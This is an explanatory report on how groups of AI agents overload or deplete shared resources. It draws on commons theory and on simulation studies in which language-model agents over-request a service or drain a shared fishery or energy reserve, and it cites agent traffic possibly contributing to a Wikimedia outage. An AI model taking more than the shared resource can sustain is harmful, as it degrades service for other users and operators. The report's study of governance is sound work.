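# Governing groups of AI agents that compete for shared resources

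## What goes wrong when AI agents share a limited resource

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a task, act through tools, observe the result and repeat, with little human direction. A company might use one agent to answer customers and another to write code. Most agents depend on limited resources that their owners share with other people, such as servers, databases, roads, electricity, or the attention of whoever reads their emails. When many agents use the same resource, the group can overload it, leave part of it idle or use it up, even if every agent does its own job correctly. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem among herders, fishers and farmers for nearly two centuries.

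Some operators of shared services already face this problem. In October 2025 GitHub, the main site where programmers store and develop software, began a plan to expand its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded it needed thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. GitHub wants much of that growth in use, so a shortage of capacity does not show that any agent misbehaved. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

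### Terms and a running example

The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. The operator runs the shared resource and can admit, limit or refuse requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats several agents as one system when they can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can meet that test without exchanging messages, for example when one finds the server busy because of another.

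In a hypothetical example, a company (the operator) runs a computing service that handles 60 requests a minute. Five organisations (the deployers) own the 100 agents that use it. The capacity ratio, C/N, is the capacity (C) divided by the number of agents (N), which here is 60/100, or 0.6 requests per agent per minute.

The service has renewing capacity, so it can handle 60 requests this minute regardless of how many it handled in the last one. Roads and buses work the same way. An empty seat on the 8.15 bus can't be saved for someone taking the 8.30. With a depletable stock, using more now leaves less for later. Fisheries and reservoirs are depletable stocks, although fisheries can recover if users leave enough fish and reservoirs can refill when it rains. A prepaid pool of credits doesn't recover until someone tops it up.

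Overload means demand above capacity in a given period. If capacity is 60 requests a minute and all 100 agents send one in the same minute, 40 requests fail or wait. Idle capacity is the opposite fault. If most of the agents hold back after a bad minute and only 45 send a request, 15 places go unused while 55 agents still have work to do. It is hard for the operator to avoid both faults, because a limit tight enough to rule out overload will often leave capacity idle.

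Depletion occurs when agents use up a shared stock. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for calling an outside software service. Each agent spends credits whenever a call would advance its task. The pool runs out well before the daily reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that spent very little.

### Why each agent gains by taking more

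The invented service can complete 300 requests in five minutes, so if each of the 100 agents sends three, it completes them all. If one agent sends six instead, the service must receive the surplus requests before it can refuse them. We assume that every two requests above capacity use up as much effort as completing one. We also assume that the service divides the requests it completes among the agents in proportion to how many each sent. The table gives the average number of requests completed for that one agent.

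| | The other 99 agents send three each | The other 99 agents send six each |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends three | 3.00 | 0.76 |
| The agent sends six | 5.91 | 1.50 |

In either column, an agent completes more requests by sending six than by sending three. A deployer that cares only about its own agent's task will therefore have the agent send six, whatever it expects the others to do. If every agent sends six, each completes 1.5 requests, half as many as when they all send three. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

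The first agent to double its requests gains 2.91 completed requests. The other 99 together lose about 4.41, less than a twentieth of a request each, and probably none of their deployers will notice.

The harm to the group depends heavily on how much capacity refusals are assumed to use. If the service could refuse surplus requests without using any capacity, it would still complete 300 requests when every agent sent six, and each agent would get three as before. Any one agent would still gain by doubling its requests, but the group would lose only the wasted messages. An operator whose service can refuse requests with little work has a much milder problem than one whose service slows down under load.

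### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's findings

In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why the cattle on England's common pastures were so stunted and the grass so bare. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he reasoned that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss. The American biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He concluded that a resource open to all ends in ruin, and that preventing this takes either private ownership or some form of coercion. Hardin did not believe appeals to conscience would work, because people who heed them would be at a disadvantage to people who do not.

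Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, studied how people manage such resources in practice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises her findings. The resources Hardin had in mind are rarely open to everyone. Bounded communities govern them under their own rules, and many irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries this way. Hardin's reasoning holds where nobody has made any rules, as in the table above.

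Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010) describes laboratory experiments with similar results. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, although they would have earned considerably more by stopping at 36. Without communication, they put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face, joint returns rose sharply, even though nobody could enforce a promise. When they could fine one another but not talk, they did so often enough that the fines substantially reduced their net returns. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible result.

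In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, the systems that farmers governed themselves tended to produce more rice, distribute water more equitably and stay in better repair than those the government ran.

Ostrom looked for specific rules that explained success but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She settled on eight broader regularities, which she called "design principles". The table's last column is a judgement about AI agents and does not come from her.

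| Design principle | What it requires | Does it assume human users? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Users know who may use the resource and where it ends | No |
| Fit with local conditions | Rules suit the place, and those who benefit more pay more | No |
| Collective choice | Most people affected can help to make and change the rules | Yes |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and its use | Partly: software can count, but a person must answer for it |
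| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and rise with repeated violations | Yes |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | Yes |
| Recognition of rights | The government accepts that users may make their own rules | Yes |
| Nested layers | Several levels of organisation govern a resource that belongs to a larger system | No |

Ostrom reports that a review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the principles, meaning that robust systems had most of the principles and failed systems did not. That is good evidence of a pattern, but the principles are not a recipe, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name for them.

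It is less clear whether the pattern extends to software. *Governance by Design* (2026) maps the eight principles onto institutions for societies of agents and notes that the principles grew out of human collective-action problems. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes them more generally as mechanisms that favour cooperation within a group over destructive competition. That may be right in theory, but a penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if its training or instructions make it respond to penalties.

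A more practical answer is to treat the deployers as the users of the resource. The five organisations in the example can meet, bargain, pay a fine and take a dispute to an arbitrator. Their agents are then roughly comparable to the fishing nets in Ostrom's cases, though the comparison is imperfect because agents, unlike nets, interpret their owners' instructions.

The operator in the example can also refuse requests, whereas no herdsman could keep others off the pasture. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by how much one person's use reduces what others can have and by how hard it is to keep people out. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, score high on both. The computing service scores high only on the first, so it is closer to private property. An open website or a person's attention is more like the pasture, because it is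 hard to keep agents out.

### What is different about AI agents

AI agents work at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of them before a person has time to intervene. Herders sharing a pasture, by contrast, can watch the grass thin over a season and call a meeting. The number of agents can also grow quickly, because a deployer can start many more from a single design, whereas a herder who wants to take more has to buy another cow.

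Those copies share the design's flaws. If 100 agents run on the same model and see the same sign that the service is not busy, they may all send their requests at once without having agreed to. Using models from different suppliers may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The comparison tested answers to questions, not requests to a server, so it is only indirect evidence that different models would crowd the same resource.

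Deployers tend to leave restraint out of an agent's instructions because a human employee would not need to be told. Most people understand without a written rule that they should not spend the whole department's budget in one morning. An agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct, and dismissal and legal liability do not deter it. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it when it runs. They argue that an agent may overlook the survival of a shared resource entirely unless someone makes it an explicit goal. In the GovSim simulations, language models with neutral instructions mostly depleted a shared stock quickly. An explicit goal may not be enough, since the agent still has to weigh it against its task.

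Much of this evidence comes from simulation or analogy. The exhausted credits are an illustration, not a recorded incident, and the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely built systems of agents designed to coordinate. This should reassure operators only a little, because agents can interfere with each other on a server even when nobody planned for them to interact.

### Who can act

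Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and can apply every control itself. If one organisation owned all 100 agents in the example, it would have no reason to let one of them double its use, because it would bear the loss of the other 99 agents' requests. An organisation can leave this tier without noticing when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with it, because the organisation does not govern that agent.

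In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have negotiated or a mediating party has set. The invented service belongs here if the operator's terms bind all five deployers. Each deployer can instruct only its own agents, and Reid and colleagues do not expect voluntary restraint to work, since an organisation that holds its agents back is soon "out-extracted" by the others. The controls they list for this failure all belong to the shared framework: usage limits, joint trials in simulation, prices or quotas, and circuit breakers, which automatically slow or stop use when total demand crosses a threshold. The framework also has to include monitoring for unwelcome cooperation, such as pricing agents settling on high prices without being instructed to.

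Open environments have no central authority, so nobody can set a quota for the whole population of agents. A deployer can cap its own agents' rate of use, confine them to infrastructure it trusts and help write shared standards. A server's operator can refuse requests to it, but may have no reliable way to tell whether a thousand requests come from a thousand deployers or from one.

An operator first has to estimate whether demand will exceed capacity in a given minute and whether a stock will last. Next, the operator has to choose a rule for sharing the resource, decide what to tell the agents about it, and prevent near-identical agents from all making the same choice. The operator then has to enforce the rule. Someone should also run the whole group together before launch and be able to stop it in time afterwards. If the resource fails anyway, the operator will need to trace the requests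 to their deployers before anyone can decide who is liable. Disclosure and legislation come after that, since both depend on knowing which of the earlier measures work.

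## Estimating whether agents will overload a shared service

Before admitting agents to a service with renewing capacity, an operator needs to estimate how much the service can handle (C), how many agents will use it (N), how often each will send a request, and how similarly the agents will act. The number of agents times their request rate gives average demand, which the operator can compare with capacity. How similarly the agents act determines how much demand varies around that average, and an operator who ignores it can badly underestimate the risk of overload.

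Estimating the first three mostly requires careful measurement. The operator should measure capacity under heavy load, because refusing surplus requests can use capacity too. It should count the agents that could be active in the busiest minute, including any copies a deployer might start, because the number of registered accounts may be much lower. It should also measure the request rate during busy periods and include retries.

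### The El Farol bar and the minority game

The standard model of this problem comes from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), which imagines 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

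Arthur, an economist, simulated the bar. Each simulated person had several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, but attendance still fluctuated from week to week. Arthur raised but did not answer the question of what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules, which is roughly the situation of agents that run on the same model.

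In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to what they called the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible record of recent winning sides. Swings in attendance are wasteful because when very few players win, more could have joined the winning side and still won. In one simulation, Challet and Zhang kept replacing the worst player with an exact copy of the best. The population filled up with copies of one player, and the result was "tremendous waste".

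Savit, Manuca and Riolo explain in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* why players with similar strategies do badly. If side A wins after a certain record of results, every strategy that would have chosen A gains a point. When the same record comes up again, about three-quarters of the players have at least one of those strategies among their two and use it, so A is crowded and loses. Players who remembered only a few rounds had few different strategies to draw on, and as a group they did worse than they would have by choosing at random. When players had somewhat longer memories, their strategies overlapped less and they did better than random.

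Both models leave out the operator. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) points out that a real bar can change its prices or take reservations. The models are still useful for estimating how badly agents would overload a service if its operator did nothing.

### How acting alike changes the risk

The hypothetical service has the same numbers as Arthur's bar, with 100 agents and capacity for 60 requests a minute. Suppose each agent sends a request in a given minute with probability 0.5. Average demand is then 50 requests a minute, ten below capacity, whether or not the agents act alike. The table shows what changes when they do act alike.

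| How the agents choose | Variance of demand | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 60 requests | Average surplus requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent independently | 25 | 5 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| Each organisation's 20 agents together | 500 | 22.4 | 18.8% | 4.4 |
| All 100 agents together | 2,500 | 50 | 50% | 20 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. One agent sends either no request or one, so it is always half a request from its mean, and its variance is 0.25. The variances of independent choices add up, so 100 agents choosing independently have a variance of 25. If an organisation's 20 agents act as one, they send either 0 or 20 requests, always 10 from their mean, so their variance is 100. Five such organisations choosing independently have a variance of 500. If all 100 agents act as one, demand is always 50 requests from its mean, and the variance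 is 2,500.

Each of the five organisations either sends requests or doesn't, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. The service overloads when four or five of them send requests, which happens in six of the 32. An operator who looked only at average demand could not distinguish this case from the one where overload is ten times rarer.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives a general formula for the variance of total demand. If each of N agents sends a request with probability p, the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' choices. ρ is 0 if agents choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same. With 100 agents split evenly among five organisations, each agent always matches the 19 others in its organisation and is independent of the rest, so ρ is 19/99, or about 0.19. This makes the variance 20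 times what it would be if all the agents chose independently.

Spare capacity also helps less when agents act alike. If agents choose independently, raising capacity from 60 to 65 cuts the chance of overload from 1.8 percent to about 0.1 percent. If each organisation's agents act together, the same increase leaves the chance at 18.8 percent, because a fourth organisation doesn't fit until capacity reaches 80. Lowering capacity from 60 to 59 raises it to 50 percent, because three organisations no longer fit. The operator therefore needs to know the sizes of the groups that act together as well as the average correlation.

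### Johnson's experiment with seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested how a group's results change as its agents become more sophisticated. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. Johnson chose models with 124 million to 410 million parameters to represent those that could run on a car or a medical device without a reliable internet connection.

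In each round, a model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicted the next figure. Separate software, which was given the capacity, calculated the probability the model assigned to demand staying within it. An agent set to follow its model tried to use the resource with that probability, an agent set to oppose its model held back with that probability, and other agents fell in between. An agent won a round if it used the resource when there was no overload or held back when there was one.

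Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each asks independently with probability C/N | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models that learn from results | Highest |
| 3 | Different models that do not learn | Between Levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different models that learn | High |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups | High, but lower than Level 4 |

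Johnson calculated results for the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. The ranking reversed when the capacity ratio, C/N, was near 0.5. Level 1 overloaded least below that ratio, while Levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded above about 0.6. Johnson found a crossover at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

He attributes the reversal to the groups that formed. Level 5 agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Opposing groups can partly cancel each other out, as *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* argued for the minority game. Splitting up also limits how many agents can move together. The squares of three, three and one add up to 19, compared with 49 for seven agents moving together. The same arithmetic made five organisations less risky than a single block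 of 100. But when capacity was abundant, grouping made overload slightly worse. With 15 agents, grouping cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

Much of the reversal may have a simpler explanation. Johnson reports that the average number of Level 5 agents seeking access stayed around three or four even when there was room for more. If seven people each flipped a coin to decide whether to seek access, the average would be 3.5. The next table compares two groups of seven whose members choose independently, one using Johnson's Level 1 rule and the other a fair coin. The figures are exact calculations and involve no AI.

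| Capacity | Overload if each asks with probability C/7 | Overload if each asks with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin flippers do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so they also cross over near a capacity ratio of 0.5. With one place they overload in 94 percent of rounds, close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson found at Level 5. A crossover near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about intelligence or groups, since any population that asks about half the time will produce one, though this doesn't prove that the agents were behaving like coins. The low overload rates when places are plentiful are also less impressive than they look, because three or four agents using a resource with six places leave two or three places idle.

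Johnson also found that some agents did well while the group did badly. When the resource had one place, the Level 5 agents that followed their models won 84.2 percent of rounds. But agents could win by staying away as well as by using the resource. Using it could not bring a win during an overload, so at most 8.5 percent of rounds could be won this way. The followers must have earned about nine in ten of their wins by staying away, which a deployer whose agent was trying to charge a car would not count as successes.

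### Whether simple, identical agents are safer

Based on these results, Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars "identical cheap firmware", but to invest in different models that learn if it has five stations.

The experiment doesn't support the first half of that advice as it stands. Johnson lists Level 1 as identical language models, but in the calculation each agent independently chooses access with probability C/N. Real cars would not know that probability unless someone told them the capacity (C) and the number of cars (N), and updated both whenever a car arrived or a charger broke.

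Level 2 agents were also identical to one another, and they did worst. The fair-coin flippers in the table cost as little to run as Level 1 agents and are also identical, yet with two places they overload the service in 77 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent for Level 1 agents. When places are scarce, agents do better when they ask independently and at the right rate. An expensive model could do the same if it set the probability of asking and separate software made the random draw, which is roughly what Mori and Johnson recommend.

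The right request rate depends on how much the operator wants to avoid overload compared with idle capacity. If each agent asks with probability C/N, average demand equals capacity, so overload is common. If the 100 agents in the example each asked independently with probability 0.6, the service would overload in 46 percent of minutes, although the surplus would average about two requests a minute. With a probability of 0.5, it would overload in 1.8 percent of minutes but leave ten places idle on average. Mori and Johnson accept that C/N does not minimise overload and use it as a reference point.

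### Tests with larger models

Johnson's models are very small and old by the standards of 2026. They did no planning, and an outside program formed the groups. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups on their own, and that many real choices are more complex than asking or holding back. An agent using a real server might delay a request, split it up or go elsewhere.

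Johnson cites the companion study by Mori and Johnson to show that the problem isn't confined to small models. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents, and told the agents the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models from the same companies. Four agents choosing the resource independently with probability C/N (here 1/2) would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

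Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in the agents' instructions and in how much randomness the software added. When three large-model agents shared one place, overload ranged from 25 percent with agents told to be cautious to 89 percent with agents told to be optimistic. That gap is more than three times the one between large and small models.

Mori and Johnson's suggestion that these agents overloaded the resource because they thought alike is also doubtful. By their own measure, there was little correlation between agents in the groups of three. The optimists could have produced their result just by asking too often, because three independent agents that each ask 80 percent of the time would exceed a capacity of one in about 90 percent of rounds.

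The 72.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Mori and Johnson's clustering result, unless the two come from different runs. With two places, an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model runs in a cluster whose average was 20.6 percent.

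An agent's request rate can also depend on habits learned in training. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents in a simulated space with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents had no assigned task and weren't told the limit, but they could talk to others nearby. In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above the limit. Takata and colleagues attribute the agents' attraction to the bar partly to social preferences in the model's training data. An operator should measure how often agents request a shared service, since their tasks alone may not predict it.

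*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on how far agents act alike. In its experiments, 11 agents played the minority game, with varying proportions running on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The correlation between Pro agents was 0.16 to 0.25, while the correlation between Flash-Lite agents was close to zero. When all 11 ran on Pro, the variance was 2.6 times what independent coin flips would produce, and each agent lost an average of 0.40 points a round. When all 11 ran on Flash-Lite, the average loss was 0.26 points, about the same as for coin flippers.

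Chong and colleagues ran each combination only one to three times, with a single pair of models, so these numbers are rough. If the same correlations held among the 100 agents in the example, the variance of demand would be about 17 to 26 times as high as if they chose independently. This is close to the variance when each organisation's agents move together.

Newer models still have trouble sharing resources, at least in simulations. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings, one of which involved a shared budget. In all four, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The study is about coordination more broadly, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often a server would overload.

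### Estimating how alike the agents are

If the agents already use the service, the operator can estimate ρ from the measured variance in demand. Suppose average demand from the 100 agents is 50 and the standard deviation is 15. The variance is then 225, nine times the 25 expected from independent choices, so ρ is 8/99, or about 0.08. The operator should compare minutes with similar expected traffic, or the usual morning rise in demand will look like correlation. Repeating the calculation for each deployer and each model can show which agents tend to use the service at the same time.

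Before launch, the operator can give each model the same test situations several times and see how often the models' choices match. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using seven language models in 64 simulated trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured the correlation in what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may not make the agents' choices much more independent. The result is based on only 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models.

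An operator adapting that method should measure the correlation between the agents' whole decisions, without removing their shared response to how busy the service is. Ross and colleagues removed the response to the price gap because it pushes prices towards their true value, which is good for the market. On a server, the equivalent is every agent sending a request when it notices that the service is quiet, which causes the overload. Similarly, *Do LLMs Beat Nash? (2026)* found that in simple games, identical reasoning helped copies of a model when they needed to make the same choice and hurt them when they needed to make different ones.

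The test situations should include events that all the agents will see at once, such as an error message, the start of the hour or an announcement from the operator.

A trial with a few agents can make a large service look safer than it is. If agents choose independently, demand varies less relative to the number of agents as that number grows. When each agent requests the service half the time, the standard deviation of demand is 5 percent of the number of agents when there are 100 of them and 0.5 percent when there are 10,000. If the correlation between agents' choices is 0.2, the standard deviation stays above 22 percent, a floor that Ross and colleagues say adding agents can't remove. An operator that expands capacity in proportion to the number of agents will therefore face surges that grow just as fast.

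## Estimating whether agents will use up a stock

With a depletable stock, the operator has to compare what agents take with what the stock regains, and follow both over many rounds.

The calculation depends on how the stock refills. For a prepaid pool of credits, the operator only has to divide the remaining credits by the rate of spending. If 100 agents together spend 50 credits an hour, 1,000 credits last 20 hours, four hours short of a daily reset. A reservoir, another example from Reid and colleagues, gains roughly as much water as the rain supplies, so over the long run agents can take the average inflow. A fishery is harder to assess because its regrowth depends on how many fish are left.

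### The logistic growth rule

The usual model for a stock of this kind is the logistic rule:

regrowth in one round = rS(1 − S/K)

S is the current stock, K is the carrying capacity (the most the resource can hold), and r is the growth rate when the stock is very small. Regrowth is close to zero in a nearly empty lake, which has few fish to breed, and in a nearly full one, which has little room for more.

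Regrowth, rS(1 − S/K), peaks when the stock S is half the carrying capacity K, because its slope, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero there. Regrowth at that point is r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take each round without shrinking the stock.

The demand-to-yield ratio is the amount agents want to take each round divided by the maximum sustainable yield. If the ratio is above 1, regrowth cannot keep up with demand at any stock level, and the stock will run out unless the agents cut back. If the ratio is below 1, the stock can support the demand, provided the stock has not already fallen too far.

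### Why the early rounds look safe

Suppose the 100 agents in the running example also share a stock that starts full, with K = 1,000 and r = 0.4. The maximum sustainable yield is 0.4 × 1,000/4, or 100 units a round. Each agent takes 1.2 units a round, so together they take 120, and the ratio of their take to the maximum sustainable yield is 120/100, or 1.2.

| Round | Stock at start | Regrowth | Taken | Stock at end |
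|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 120 | 880 |
| 2 | 880 | 42 | 120 | 802 |
| 6 | 665 | 89 | 120 | 634 |
| 12 | 518 | 100 | 120 | 498 |
| 19 | 368 | 93 | 120 | 341 |
| 25 | 129 | 45 | 120 | 54 |
| 26 | 54 | 21 | 75 | 0 |

Every agent gets all it asks for until round 26. With the agents taking 120 units a round, the stock's decline slows at first, from 120 units in the first round to 78 in the second and 20 in the twelfth. It then speeds up, because the stock falls below 500 in round 12 and each further loss reduces the next round's regrowth. The early slowdown looks much like the one that would occur if the agents took 90 units a round, but in that case the stock would settle at about 658.

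The demand-to-yield ratio is the warning sign to track because it gives an earlier warning than the stock level and is already 1.2 in round 1. For an alarm based on the stock level, half the carrying capacity is the latest sensible point. In round 13, the agents could stop the decline by cutting their take from 120 to just under 100, but by round 25 they would have to cut it to 45.

The operator can estimate r and K from its own records. Regrowth is the change in the stock plus the amount taken. Regrowth divided by the stock falls in a straight line as the stock rises. In the table, this ratio is 0.048 at a stock of 880 and 0.134 at 665. A line through the two points gives an r of 0.4, the ratio at an empty stock, and a K of 1,000, the stock at which the ratio reaches zero. Real records are noisier, and small errors in the estimates matter. If r were really 0.35, the yield would be 87.5,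 and a take of 95 that had seemed safe would eventually empty the stock.

### The energy-reserve experiment

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents hold back when the ratio rises above 1. In each run, four copies of one model played electricity users who had a solar-style surplus by day and needed power at night. They shared a reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), started half full and regrew by the logistic rule.

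Each user needed 10 kWh a night and could cover 7.25 kWh with its own daytime surplus. That left 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total, to draw from the reserve or do without. Users could also switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, add surplus to the reserve, or buy expensive power from the grid. The researchers kept demand fixed and varied the reserve's growth rate to give maximum sustainable yields of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh.

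The reserve gap is the average shortfall below half of capacity, as a share of that halfway level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The table gives averages over ten runs of 24 rounds each.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
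| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

At a ratio of 1.1, the average reserve fell below half between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs ended up with an effectively empty reserve. At this higher ratio, at least 93 percent of the grid power that users had to buy was needed in the second half of the run, so a 12-round trial would have missed nearly all of it.

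The good results at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Users that stored their daytime surplus and requested the rest of their demand would have drawn at most 11 kWh a night. That is within the maximum sustainable yield at both ratios, so the reserve could last even if no agent was trying to preserve it.

The users could have avoided the depletion at 1.2 with a small cut in demand. If each had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible demand every night, the group's draw would have stayed close to what the reserve could replace.

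### Would patient users have done better?

Hardin's herders ruin the pasture because each one gains by doing so. To check whether that was true here, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested users would behave under the same rules. They assumed that each user would choose whatever served it best given what the others did, and would value service in later rounds somewhat less than service now.

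These users kept the reserve at or above half at all four ratios when they valued service one round later at 95 percent of service now. When they valued it at 90 percent, they drained the reserve, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. A selfish user who cares enough about its own future supply therefore has reason to hold back, but the real agents did not hold back.

The calculation is approximate. It considers only users who keep to fixed proportions whatever the state of the reserve, and the search stopped at a solution once it found no switch that would gain a user more than about 5 percent. The margin is also narrow, since the gap disappears only at a weight of about 94 percent.

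The study describes the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers, but adds that limited planning or a poor grasp of regrowth could produce the same pattern. Grok's results have an even simpler explanation. Under the study's rules, four users who do no planning, store all their surplus and request exactly their unmet demand every night would empty the reserve in round 14, with a gap of about 0.58. Grok's runs emptied it in round 14.3 on average, with a gap of 0.576.

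At a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 with greater reasoning effort, but the gaps for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

Several features of the experiment made depletion more likely. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own supply. They warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but never asked the agents to preserve it. The agents could not communicate, and they had no record of the reserve falling because they saw only its current state. But they knew the expected inflow and that there were four users in the same role, so they could have worked out that demand was probably too high.

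All four agents in a run were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed group would do. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions. A real battery also doesn't recharge by the logistic rule, so the round numbers don't carry over to an actual energy system.

### GovSim and what newer models do

The best-known earlier test is GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) to study how language models manage a shared stock. In its fishing setting, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses. The other two settings use the same arithmetic with sheep on a pasture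 and factories that pollute a river.

Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. When the researchers removed the monthly conversation for the four best models, overuse rose by about 22 percent. The resource lasted four months longer on average when they gave each agent a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. The sentence was meant to prompt moral reasoning, but it also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate.

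Those models are now more than two years old. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on being given an explicit limit.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which tested eight newer models on a version of the fishery where each of five agents needs seven units a round to survive. In some runs the agents could write their own fishing laws. The table covers the 40 runs per condition in which they could talk but not make laws.

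| Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Demand-to-yield ratio | Lake lasted 12 rounds with an agent left | Lake lasted and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 0.70 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 1.08 at the end | 20% | 5% |
| Falls to 28 | 1.25 at the end | 20% | 0% |

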